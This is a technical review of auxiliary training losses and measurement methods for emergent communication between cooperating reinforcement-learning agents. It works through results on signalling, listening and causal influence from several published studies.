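# Auxiliary training losses for grounding messages between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents, and whether the messages carry what they are meant to carry

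## How agents learn to send messages, and three things "carrying information" can mean

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent, usually a neural network, picks actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to increase later rewards. In cooperative problems all the agents earn the same reward, and often each sees only part of what matters. For example, a drone may see where a target is, while a ground vehicle has to drive there. Researchers give such agents a channel for messages and let them develop their own code during training. The result is usually called emergent communication. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) defines it as communication that develops through interaction among artificial agents, without anyone programming it in advance.

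Training on reward alone often produces poor codes. The agents may not use the channel at all, or the messages may track the sender's situation closely without changing the receiver's behaviour. One common remedy is to ground the messages, which means tying them to something outside the code, such as the sender's observation. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes grounding methods as auxiliary supervised objectives that complement reinforcement learning. Grounded messages may still not carry what their designer intended, and "carry" can mean more than one thing.

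### A team with partial views

The standard model of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a Dec-POMDP as having a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. An observation function gives the probability of what each agent then observes. A single reward function R(s, a) gives the whole team a shared reward that depends on the state s and the joint action a. The agents try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted.

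No agent sees the global state s. Each acts on its own history of observations and actions, because a single observation seldom determines the state. In practice a recurrent network compresses that history into a hidden state, which it updates at every step.

When agents have a communication channel, each one chooses a message as well as an action at every step, and the other agents receive the message as input one step later. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) studies "cheap talk", in which messages carry no penalty and affect the environment only through the agents who receive them. Amato notes that if messages were also instantaneous, noiseless and unlimited in size, the best policy would be for every agent to share every observation at every step, and a single controller could then run the team. Sharing everything is usually intractable,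 so the agents have to learn what is worth sending.

Agents can learn to send messages through centralised or independent training. Centralised training uses the global state, or other agents' data or gradients, but the trained agents act only on local information and messages. In independent training, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. This requires less of the designer but makes it harder for the agents to develop a shared code.

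### Messages as actions, and messages as wires

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the two methods on which most later work builds.

Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network takes in the observation, the last message received and the hidden state, and outputs an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, for every environment action and, separately, for every message. The agent picks the highest value in each set and now and then picks at random in order to explore. If good rewards follow a message, its estimated value in that situation rises. Nothing else shapes the code, and no gradient passes from one agent to another. (Foerster and colleagues also ran a version in which all agents share one set of weights, which makes the training partly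 centralised.)

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training, which requires centralised training. The sender outputs a real number that goes directly into the receiver's network, so the error in the receiver's Q-values flows back through the message into the sender's weights. This gives the sender a direction in which to adjust its message, whereas a RIAL sender learns only whether the symbol it sent turned out well. During training, DIAL adds noise to the message and squashes it with a logistic function, which drives the values towards two extremes. At test time, a threshold turns each value into one bit. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that such a continuous channel in effect turns the team into a single large network.

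Foerster and colleagues compared RIAL and DIAL on small puzzles. In one, prisoners visit a room one at a time and must use a single light switch to work out when all of them have been there. With three agents, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that had separate weights did no better than agents without a communication channel. In another puzzle, each agent had to convey a handwritten digit one bit at a time and was rewarded only at the end. DIAL reached the optimal protocol, but RIAL failed to learn.

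Both ideas remain in use. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) reports that agents often learn to communicate end to end, by backpropagation through all the differentiable parts. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents choose communication actions alongside game actions and learn both from the task reward, with no auxiliary communication objective.

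### Why reward alone can leave the channel empty

If the sender emits symbols at random, the receiver can learn nothing from them, so ignoring them is a best response. If the receiver ignores them, every symbol earns the sender the same reward, so the sender has nothing to learn from. Game theorists call this pair of behaviours a babbling equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by changing on its own.

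*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal example. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, the sender sees which, and the receiver must pick the matching action. The team's average reward is 0.5 without messages and 1 with an agreed two-symbol code. Even with a channel available, babbling is still an equilibrium, in which the sender's messages don't depend on the state and the receiver ignores them. A training run that ends with an unused channel has therefore converged to the worse equilibrium, and a wider channel will not help.

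Foerster and colleagues illustrate the trap with a game whose reward is +1 or −1, depending on a bit the sender sees, a bit the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Before the agents share a code, each message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so its average reward and estimated value are both 0. The expected error that a RIAL sender learns from is therefore also 0. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the positive and negative cases need not cancel. This requires the receiver's value estimates to depend at least slightly on the message.

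Babbling can persist even if the sender happens to favour one symbol slightly in state A. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the agents fail to develop this slight preference into a shared code when the task has a single best policy without messages. Suppose state A occurs 70% of the time and a weak signal moves the receiver's belief in A to 65% or 75%. Choosing A is right either way, so the receiver should still ignore the signal. Entropy bonuses, which many algorithms use to keep agents exploring, make the problem worse by pushing the sender's messages back towards randomness.

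Reward alone can be enough when the receiver responds to even slightly informative messages. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a Q-learning sender facing a receiver who always best-responds to the sender's current policy. When the two shared interests, the sender learned to send informative messages even if its initial policy was uninformative. In the baseline, every attracting outcome secured at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, though exploration could keep the sender from fully revealing its information. But this setup has two advantages that two neural networks learning together lack. The receiver knows the sender's policy at every moment, and its best action is an average that shifts with any change in belief.

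Such networks learn to communicate well in some experiments and poorly in others. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) simulated an aerial observer that sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle that must drive there, with a channel of 2 bits per decision. Without any auxiliary loss, RIAL succeeded in 0.998 of episodes and a DIAL-style sender limited to four symbols in 0.983, against 0.242 for the best scripted controller without a channel. In a harder task, two robot arms move one object and only one of them knows the target. There the DIAL-style sender reached 0.562, statistically indistinguishable from 0.494 with no messages, and RIAL reached 0.691. A hand-written sender with the same four symbols reached 0.936, so the channel had enough capacity. When Chauhan and Bera first paired the learned sender with a partner already trained on the hand-written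 code, success rose to 0.857. That run also inherited trained movement policies and had twice the training, which inflates the gain, but it does show that the learned channel could hold a working code, even though the agents mostly failed to find one from scratch.

### Adding an auxiliary loss

An auxiliary loss gives the sender something to learn before the receiver listens. The general form is

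total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × auxiliary loss,

where the weight β sets how much the extra term counts. The auxiliary loss might measure how badly a small decoder network reconstructs the sender's observation from the message, for instance.

The most important difference between the loss terms is which weights each can change. A sender typically has an encoder, which turns observations and memory into internal features, followed by separate output layers for actions and messages. The reward gradient from the sender's own experience can change all of these. A reconstruction loss on the message changes the decoder, the message layer and the encoder beneath it. It cannot change the receiver's policy unless the agents share weights or the designer lets its gradient reach that policy. If gradients do cross the channel, as in DIAL, the receiver's reinforcement-learning loss also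 changes the sender's messages, so both terms affect the same weights. In a recent example, *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the message encoder receives gradients from the receivers' policy and critic (the network that estimates future reward) and from an auxiliary prediction loss.

A loss on messages can therefore make them informative without making the receiver act on them. The receiver learns to do that only from its reward or from a separate loss on the receiver.

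More informative messages are not always more useful. Eccles and colleagues warn that much of what a sender knows is useless for the task, so an informative message may crowd out a helpful one on a narrow channel. In a small problem that Chauhan and Bera could solve exactly, the code that best reconstructed the state lost 47% of the value that communication could have added at the same bit rate, a figure they limit to that family of problems. The weight on an auxiliary reward is also hard to set. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), an added reward for messages that influenced the receiver's value estimate destabilised learning of the main task when its coefficient was high and had no effect when it was low.

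### Counting bits in a room with four quadrants

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely options have 2. The mutual information between a message M and some fact X is

I(M; X) = H(X) − H(X | M),

the uncertainty about X before the message minus the average uncertainty left after it. The quantity is symmetric, so H(M) − H(M | X) gives the same number. It is zero exactly when M and X are statistically independent.

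Now suppose a room has a goal in one of four equally likely quadrants, and only the sender sees the goal. The receiver can go to one quadrant, and the team earns 1 if the goal is there and 0 otherwise. The sender also sees the colour of the wall, which has four equally likely values and is unrelated to the goal.

| Code | Bits about the sender's observation | Bits about the goal | What the receiver does | Success |
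|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One symbol per quadrant | 2 | 2 | Goes to the quadrant indicated | 1 |
| (b) "Left" or "right" | 1 | 1 | Picks a quadrant on that side | 1/2 |
| (c) One symbol per quadrant | 2 | 2 | Ignores the messages | 1/4 |
| (d) One symbol per wall colour | 2 | 0 | Ignores or obeys them | 1/4 |

In (b) the message cuts four options to two, so uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and the receiver guesses right half the time. The senders in (a) and (c) are identical, so no measurement of messages and observations could distinguish the two cases. The messages in (d) carry as much information as those in (a), and a decoder trained to recover the wall colour from them would score perfectly.

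Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change how the receiver behaves. Case (c) has signalling without listening, while case (d) can have both. For example, a receiver that goes top left on red, top right on blue and so on follows every message but still finds the goal only one time in four.

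There are three separate questions about any trained team: whether the messages contain information, whether it is the information the designer intended, and whether the receiver uses it. An auxiliary loss usually relates to the first question, and to the second only to the extent that its target was well chosen. Task reward relates to all three at once, so a rise in reward is hard to interpret.

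The number of bits does not determine the reward, even for a receiver that makes the best use of them. A code that separates "top left" from "anywhere else" carries only 0.81 bits about the goal, less than a left/right code, but both give a success rate of 1/2. The number of bits also does not identify the code. Four symbols can be assigned to four quadrants in 24 ways, which all carry 2 bits and are equally rewarding, but a receiver trained on one will misread most of the others.

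Chauhan and Bera's sector task is close to a physical version of this room, but its messages were less clear-cut than in case (a). Pairs that trained together succeeded in 98.0% of episodes, compared with 14.4% for senders and receivers from different training runs. Within a run, the symbols reflected the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer about equally. A decoder that predicted the sector from the symbol alone was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. The vehicle nearly always arrived when the pair had trained together, even though the four symbols did not reliably name the four sectors.

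## Matrix games in which messages looked meaningful but changed nothing

To support their distinction between positive signalling and positive listening, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next actions and passed the usual checks for communication. But the messages had almost no effect on the agents who received them.

### The game

A payoff matrix lists an agent's reward for every combination of the two agents' actions. In each round, both agents see both matrices. One agent sends a symbol, the other reads it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time and collect their rewards. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds. Lowe and colleagues gave each agent 2, 4 or 8 actions and an alphabet of 4, 6 or 10 symbols, always enough to name every action.

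Neither agent has private information about the payoffs, so messages are useful mainly for telling the other agent what the sender is about to do. Even this information was useless when the payoffs stayed the same from round to round. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the agents settled on one action each, and in zero-sum games they cycled between actions without communicating. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new payoffs each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, which made the other agent harder to predict and gave the messages a possible use.

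Each agent was a small neural network whose hidden layers fed separate linear output layers for the action, the message and an estimate of reward. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes a choice more likely when the reward that follows is higher than expected. Most results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 games.

### Three measures

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency (SC) to check how reliably a sender's symbol goes with its own action. They used a score scaled from 0 to 1. Lowe and colleagues used plain mutual information:

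SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

Here m is an agent's message, a is the same agent's next action, and p(a, m) is the share of games in which the two occur together. SC measures only signalling, since the formula does not include the receiver. It also misses some signalling, because a message about something the sender saw scores zero if it is unrelated to the sender's next action.

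Instantaneous coordination (IC), also from Jaques and colleagues, uses the same formula with a as the receiver's next action. It is meant to measure listening, but averaging over games can hide a response that depends on context. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its action, and the receiver's best reply is to match it in half the games and do the opposite in the other half. Across all the games, each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so IC is 0 even though the receiver acts on every message.

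IC can also be high when the receiver ignores the messages. Suppose one set of payoffs leads the sender to send symbol A and the receiver to play action 1, while another leads to B and action 2. The symbol then predicts the action perfectly, even if the receiver never reads it, because both depend on the payoffs. High IC is therefore sufficient evidence of listening only when the symbol and the action have no such common cause, although Lowe and colleagues' summary table lists it as sufficient.

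Their own measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), avoids both problems by intervening. The experimenter holds one game fixed, feeds the receiver each possible message in turn and records how its action probabilities change. For a single game,

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ],

where p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in this game, p(a | m) is the receiver's probability of action a after reading m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over messages. The reported figure is the mean over many games. In the example of truthful announcements, if each announcement is equally likely within a game, CIC is 1 bit. In the example of the common cause it is 0.

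The formula has a blind spot of its own. If the sender is certain to send one particular symbol in a given game, p(a | m) and p(a) are identical and CIC is 0, even if the receiver would obey any symbol it got. A perfect code with a perfectly obedient receiver would therefore score nothing. Giving every symbol equal weight solves this. The senders in the matrix games were random enough that the blind spot cannot by itself explain low scores: in 2×2 games the average entropy of their messages was 1.116 nats out of a possible 1.386. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

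### What the measures showed

The agents seemed to be communicating, according to the signalling measures. In 2×2 games, speaker consistency (SC) was 0.187 nats, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols. Context independence, which scores how closely symbols and concepts match one to one, was 0.408 compared with 0.137. Plots of the trained policies showed an agent clearly signalling its next action.

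Average CIC, by contrast, was at or just above the reported minimum for a receiver that messages do not affect at all. It was 1.408 against a minimum of 1.386 in 2×2 games, 1.797 against 1.792 in 4×4, and 2.303 against 2.303 in 8×8. Under the formula above, such a receiver should score 0. The reported minimums equal the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols, so the published values include a constant unrelated to influence. In 2×2 games, only 0.022 nats of the average is above the minimum, whereas the full 1.408 is twice the largest influence possible with two actions, 0.693 nats.

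CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the 2×2 games, and in 97.9% and 99.9% of the games at the two larger sizes. Changing the message therefore had almost no effect on the receiver in most games, though it had some effect in about a tenth of the smallest ones.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under three conditions. In the first, each agent received random symbols throughout training instead of its partner's messages, so no message could affect anyone's behaviour or learning. In the second, each agent had entirely separate networks for actions and messages. In the third, the message layer kept its random initial weights.

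| Training condition | SC, 2×2 | SC, 4×4 | SC, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Random symbols replace all received messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |
| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |

Scrambling the messages left SC unchanged within the margin of error (the standard error is about 0.04 in both 2×2 cases) and did not change reward. The senders' messages tracked their actions just as closely when the receiver could not read them, so the pattern cannot have arisen because the messages helped the receiver.

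### Why messages tracked actions anyway

The network's structure explains this. The action layer is linear, so it can produce the correct action only if the last hidden layer has already grouped inputs by the action they call for. Training on reward produces this grouping. In the normal design, the message layer is also linear and reads the same hidden features. Inputs that call for different actions therefore reach it as clearly different vectors, and almost any weights will turn them into different message probabilities.

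Random weights alone can make an agent's messages correlate with its actions. Suppose a hidden unit is +1 when the agent is about to take action 1 and −1 when it is about to take action 2, and an untrained message layer scores symbol A at 0.5 times that unit and symbol B at −0.5 times. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, so the agent sends A 73% of the time before action 1 and 27% before action 2. If both actions are equally common, SC is 0.11 nats, more than half the value in the real 2×2 games.

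The other two conditions in the table fit this account. An untrained message layer still gave an SC of 0.171 in 2×2 games, while separate networks cut it to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues write that SC "completely disappears" with separate networks, but this overstates the 4×4 result of 0.124, which is about a quarter of the normal value and far above the 0.008 they measured for random messages. A separate message network still receives the payoffs as input and learns from reward, so some of the link between messages and actions may have another cause.

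A message that tracks the sender's actions by accident could still help a receiver that learned to use it. To find out why the agents hadn't learned to, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the other agent's action from either an agent's inputs or its last hidden layer. Removing the other agent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The payoff matrices already showed what the other agent was likely to do, so a receiver gained little from using the message.

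The pattern also held with a different algorithm. These agents played repeated games with a memory of the last five rounds and were trained with A2C, which learns from several future rewards. In 2×2 games, SC was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

### Why switching the channel off can mislead

Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on a test for listening that replaces trained agents' messages with zeros and checks whether reward falls, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. In the matrix games, a message is a list of numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a list of all zeros never occurs in training. Suppose every symbol adds the same amount to some hidden unit in the receiver. The symbols then carry no information for the receiver, but the rest of its network has adjusted to that constant amount.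 Zeroing the message removes it, so reward may fall even though no information was lost.

They recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, both from scratch. If the channel raises reward, the agents are probably using it. If it doesn't, they may still be communicating, because agents without a channel can sometimes reach the same reward by settling on a convention. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the extra network capacity that comes with a channel may help agents learn even if they never use the channel to communicate. The scrambled-message condition is a good control for this because its agents have the same architecture as the normal ones and receive symbols of the same form, but no information passes between them.

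Inspecting the receiver's weights on incoming messages shows whether it uses the messages only if those weights are all zero, in which case it cannot. In the matrix games, these weights were about as large as those on the payoffs, although the messages had little effect.

Lowe and colleagues mainly recommend intervening, first by changing the message to see whether the receiver acts differently, then by changing the fact the message supposedly reports to see whether the message changes. They also recommend using several measures, because agents or researchers can exploit a single one. Using several measures is even more important when one becomes a training target, as with Jaques and colleagues' reward for influencing other agents.

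Papers can use the same name for different measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines speaker consistency as the average similarity of messages that accompany the same type of event. An agent that always sent the same message would get a perfect score on that measure, but 0 on the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues used. The wireless communication paper also measures listening by the gain in reward when communication is enabled, which does not show directly how any message changed the receiver's behaviour.

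### How far the result reaches

The matrix games were not cooperative, because each agent had its own payoffs and what helped one could hurt the other. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) gave a sender and a receiver separate targets on a circle. Each agent scored better the closer the receiver's guess landed to that agent's own target. The agents learned to pass more information when their targets were closer together. With discrete messages and targets 120° apart, they passed almost none. Agents that share a reward therefore have more reason to listen than those in the matrix games.

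Influence is also weaker evidence of mutually beneficial communication when agents' interests conflict. When Noukhovitch and colleagues switched to real-valued messages, the receiver in highly competitive games worked out its own target almost perfectly, while the sender usually did worse than with no communication. The messages strongly influenced the receiver but harmed the sender. The researchers call this manipulation and note that causal influence cannot distinguish it from communication that benefits both sides.

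The published CIC also measures only how a single symbol affects the next action. That was enough in games that end after one action. In a longer task, a receiver might store a message in memory and act on it ten steps later, which one-step CIC would not detect. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages and following the behaviour of nearby agents over a longer period, but they did not test this.

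The researchers conjecture that signalling without listening can occur wherever actions and messages share hidden features, which is a frequent design, but they do not claim that it is common. This mechanism does not depend on conflicting payoffs, so it could also affect cooperative teams. The receivers ignored the messages for a reason more specific to these games, where both agents saw all the payoffs. A receiver that cannot see the goal has much more to gain from a message about it.

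### A cooperative case from 2025

The same difficulty of interpretation arises in *Engineered over Emergent Communication in MARL* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), another version of which is titled *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents on a 6×6 grid share a reward for reaching two different goals. A single policy network produces each agent's action and a one-bit message. No auxiliary loss shapes the messages.

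Hill and colleagues first tabulated how often each agent took each action after each message. When both agents could see both goals, one of them moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% after a 1. Hill and colleagues call the messages "strongly correlated" with the receiver's actions, but even in this agent's table, which is the more uneven of the two, the message carries at most about 0.025 bits about the next action, regardless of how often each symbol was sent. The table also has the same common-cause problem as IC. Both agents see the same goals, so a message that reflects the goals will correlate with the receiver's movements even if the receiver ignores it.

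Hill and colleagues then replaced every message with 0. The share of episodes in which both agents went straight to different goals fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. They describe this result as "confirming that the learned protocol conveys useful information for coordination". When agents could see goals only within three cells, replacing the messages reduced the success rate from 31.89% to 30.26%, and they write that the protocol "significantly improved performance" in this setting.

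The numbers do not support such firm conclusions. Hill and colleagues do not report error bars or the number of training runs or test episodes. At this success rate, a difference of 0.8 percentage points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with roughly 12,000 independent test episodes per condition, and the difference of 1.63 points under partial observability only with about 6,000. Even then, the result would apply only to the particular agents tested, since another training run might produce a different code.

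The small drops don't prove that the messages were useless either. Because 0 is one of this channel's two ordinary symbols, it is less foreign to the receiver as a replacement message than a list of zeros is in the matrix games. But replacing messages with 0 doesn't change those that were already 0. If the agents mostly sent 0, the test altered very little, and Hill and colleagues do not report how often each symbol was sent. Messages can also change the path a receiver takes without changing whether the receiver arrives, which would not show up in success rates. Measuring the receiver's action probabilities under both symbols, in the same situation, would have tested more directly whether the messages affected its actions.

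A separate experiment compared agents trained with and without the channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. On a 10×10 grid, with a viewing range of two cells and up to 200 steps, agents with the one-bit channel succeeded in 30.8% of episodes and agents without it in none. This is much stronger evidence that the channel mattered, at least in that harder setting. It does not establish that the messages carried useful information, because a score of zero may mean training failed for the agents without a channel. A third group, trained with scrambled messages, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

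## Losses that reward speaking and listening without fixing the content

Lowe and colleagues used positive signalling and positive listening to examine agents after training. Eccles and colleagues turned both into auxiliary losses, one for the sender and one for the receiver, and added them to RIAL with independent training. Neither loss specifies what a message should be about. They are meant to get a team out of the babbling equilibrium, because once one agent treats the symbols as different from each other, the other has something to learn from.

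### The sender's loss

Write x for the sender's history, meaning everything it has observed, done and received so far. The mutual information between its message m and that history is

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

The first term is highest when the sender uses all symbols equally often overall. The second is lowest when each history determines the symbol. Both are easy to estimate from a batch of episodes. The sender's network outputs a probability for every symbol at every step, which gives the conditional entropy exactly. Averaging those probabilities over the batch approximates the overall distribution.

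The obvious loss is −I(m; x), but when Eccles and colleagues tried it, the agents learned poor codes. They suspect two causes, both of which arise because a sender minimizes this loss by picking one symbol with certainty in each situation. First, the gradient of the entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches 0. Second, the sender cannot gradually revise its code. For example, a sender might send A with probability 0.99 in some situation, although B would be better because A already stands for something else. Any gradual shift from A to B passes a point where no symbol has a probability above one half. The entropy rises from 0.08 bits at the start to at least 1 bit at that point, so the conditional entropy term gets worse before it gets better.

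Their actual loss therefore replaces zero conditional entropy with a target:

signalling loss = −H(m) + λ (H(m | x) − H_target)².

The paper's algorithm uses this form, but its printed equation attaches λ to the first term instead. The target in the paper is typically about half the maximum entropy. With the five symbols of the second experiment, that is 0.8 nats, just above the barrier of 1 bit (0.69 nats), so a sender can change which symbol it uses most without the loss rising along the way. With three symbols or fewer, the same rule would put the target below the barrier.

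The drawback is some deliberate noise in the messages. A sender that used all five symbols equally often and met the target exactly would convey 1.17 bits about its history per message, out of a possible 2.32. That information could concern anything in the history, including the wall colour in the room with four quadrants.

### The receiver's loss

The receiver's loss builds on the causal influence of communication (CIC), which compares the receiver's action probabilities under different messages. Eccles and colleagues extended it from the latest message to all the messages received so far. At every step, the receiver's network runs twice on the same observations and actions, once with the real messages and once with zeros in their place from the start of the episode. The second pass keeps its own hidden state, and a cross-entropy loss trains it to reproduce the first pass's action probabilities.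 Without the messages, it can at best predict the receiver's average action probabilities across the messages that might have arrived. Lowe and colleagues' warning about zeroed messages applies less here, because the network trains on the zeros.

The listening loss rewards distance between the two sets of probabilities:

listening loss = −Σₐ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |.

Here x is the receiver's history, x′ is the same history without messages, π is the receiver's policy and π̄ is the learned copy. The gradient of this loss changes only π. If a receiver goes left 90% of the time after A and 10% after B, and both symbols are equally common, the copy learns to go left 50% of the time. The distance is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 after either symbol. Eccles and colleagues found training more stable with this distance than with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability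 distribution is from another. A version that removed only the latest message from the history did not improve on their baseline.

Eccles and colleagues warn that most policies that satisfy these losses earn little reward, and that the problem is worse for listening than for signalling. In the room with four quadrants, for example, if the sender names the quadrant with one of four symbols, all 24 ways a receiver can match symbols to quadrants give the same listening loss, −1.5. The receiver always finds the goal with one of these matchings and never finds it with nine of them. Eccles and colleagues therefore intended the losses only to get agents to use the channel, and relied on the task reward to make the code useful. They gave the losses small weights, between 0.001 and 0.1.

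### Two experiments with 50 runs per setting

In the first task, each agent sees an image of a different handwritten digit. The sender picks one of 20 symbols, and the receiver must name the sum of the two digits. Both earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the best average reward the agents can achieve is 0.1, and Eccles and colleagues called a run good if it ended above 0.2.

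The second task, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps. Four vertical tunnels lead down from a corridor at the top of a grid, and a treasure lies at the bottom of one of them. The receiver walks in the top corridor and can enter the tunnels, but sees only a 5×5 square around itself. The sender walks in a separate corridor below, where it can see the treasure but cannot reach it. At every step the sender can send one of five symbols. Each time the receiver collects the treasure, both agents earn a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears in a random tunnel. A run counts as good if its final reward is above 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without a channel.

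| Auxiliary losses | Digits: good runs | Digits: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 14.67 | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 14.95 | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.69 | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.41 | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly on the digit task. At intervals during training, they calculated how much reward an ideal receiver could gain from the current sender's messages, and how much an ideal sender could gain from the current receiver's responses. Without auxiliary losses, both figures stayed low. With the signalling loss, the receiver's potential gain rose before the sender's, while with the listening loss, the sender's rose first. Each loss thus gave the other agent a reason to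 learn, as intended. Poor tuning probably does not explain the failures without the losses, since a search over entropy bonuses found no setting that beat 0.1.

In Treasure Hunt, the losses mainly made a code more likely to emerge. Using both losses raised the mean reward by 2.69, and the change in the share of good runs would alone have produced about three quarters of that rise. Good runs with only the signalling loss earned no more than good runs without any auxiliary loss. Many runs, with or without the losses, stopped at a partial code. In some, the sender reported on a single tunnel and left the receiver to search the other three. Such a report carries at most 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to specify the treasure's location.

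*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) later used the two losses as a baseline. In one task, adding a communication channel raised reward by 0.552 when the agents were trained with the losses, but made no clear difference without them.

### What the symbols stood for

Among the Treasure Hunt runs that used both losses, Eccles and colleagues examined the one with the median final reward and the one with the highest. In the median run, the sender walked to the rightmost tunnel and reported on it for the rest of the episode. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

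The best run's code was harder to read. The treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 48% and 44% of the time for two of the symbols, and in the leftmost tunnel 56% of the time for a third. No single symbol marked a tunnel as reliably as the best symbol in the median run, although the team earned more reward. A receiver with recurrent memory can combine several symbols, which a table of single symbols does not show.

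The symbols also cannot have reflected only the treasure's location. In the median run, two symbols occurred with almost the same distribution of treasure locations, but the receiver moved up 20% of the time after one and 78% of the time after the other. The symbols may also have reflected the stage of the search or the receiver's position.

Eccles and colleagues tested whether the receiver acted on the messages by replacing every message after the first 100 steps of an episode with the symbol that most strongly marked one tunnel. They then counted the steps the receiver took to get near the bottom of that tunnel, ending the count just before the treasure would come into view. The average fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1 in the median run and from 85.4 to 41.3 in the best run, over 100 episodes each.

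This is much stronger evidence of listening than a correlation, because the experimenters chose the symbol and the receiver could not see whether the treasure was there. The receiver also responded in the direction that the symbol's usual meaning suggests. But the test covered only one symbol in each of two runs, and the evidence that the sender's symbol depends on the treasure is still correlational. Lowe and colleagues would advise also moving the treasure and checking whether the symbol changes.

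### Rewarding the sender for influence

Jaques and colleagues had earlier tried to encourage communication by paying the sender for influence over others. At each step, the sender's extra reward is

c = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where aⱼ is the next action of receiver j, sⱼ is what that receiver observes, and the second distribution averages over the messages the sender might have sent. The receivers learn only from their own task reward. Jaques and colleagues argued that influential messages must therefore be useful, since nothing compels a receiver to act on a message that does not help it.

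Eccles and colleagues tested this reward in both of their tasks. None of the 50 digit runs was good, and in Treasure Hunt the reward brought no significant improvement over a channel without auxiliary losses. They explain that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential way to send messages does not depend on what the sender sees. If the receiver responds very differently to messages A and B, for example, choosing between them by coin toss earns a large reward, while always sending A earns nothing because the formula compares each message with the average. The coin tosses contain no information about the digit, so the receiver has no reason to listen. The signalling loss avoids this failure because it requires messages to depend on the sender's history.

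Jaques and colleagues had reported much better results in two games in which five agents collect apples for themselves. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. With a channel and the influence reward, the group's final reward was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for agents with neither. Agents with a channel but no influence reward also did worse for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on the influence reward alone.

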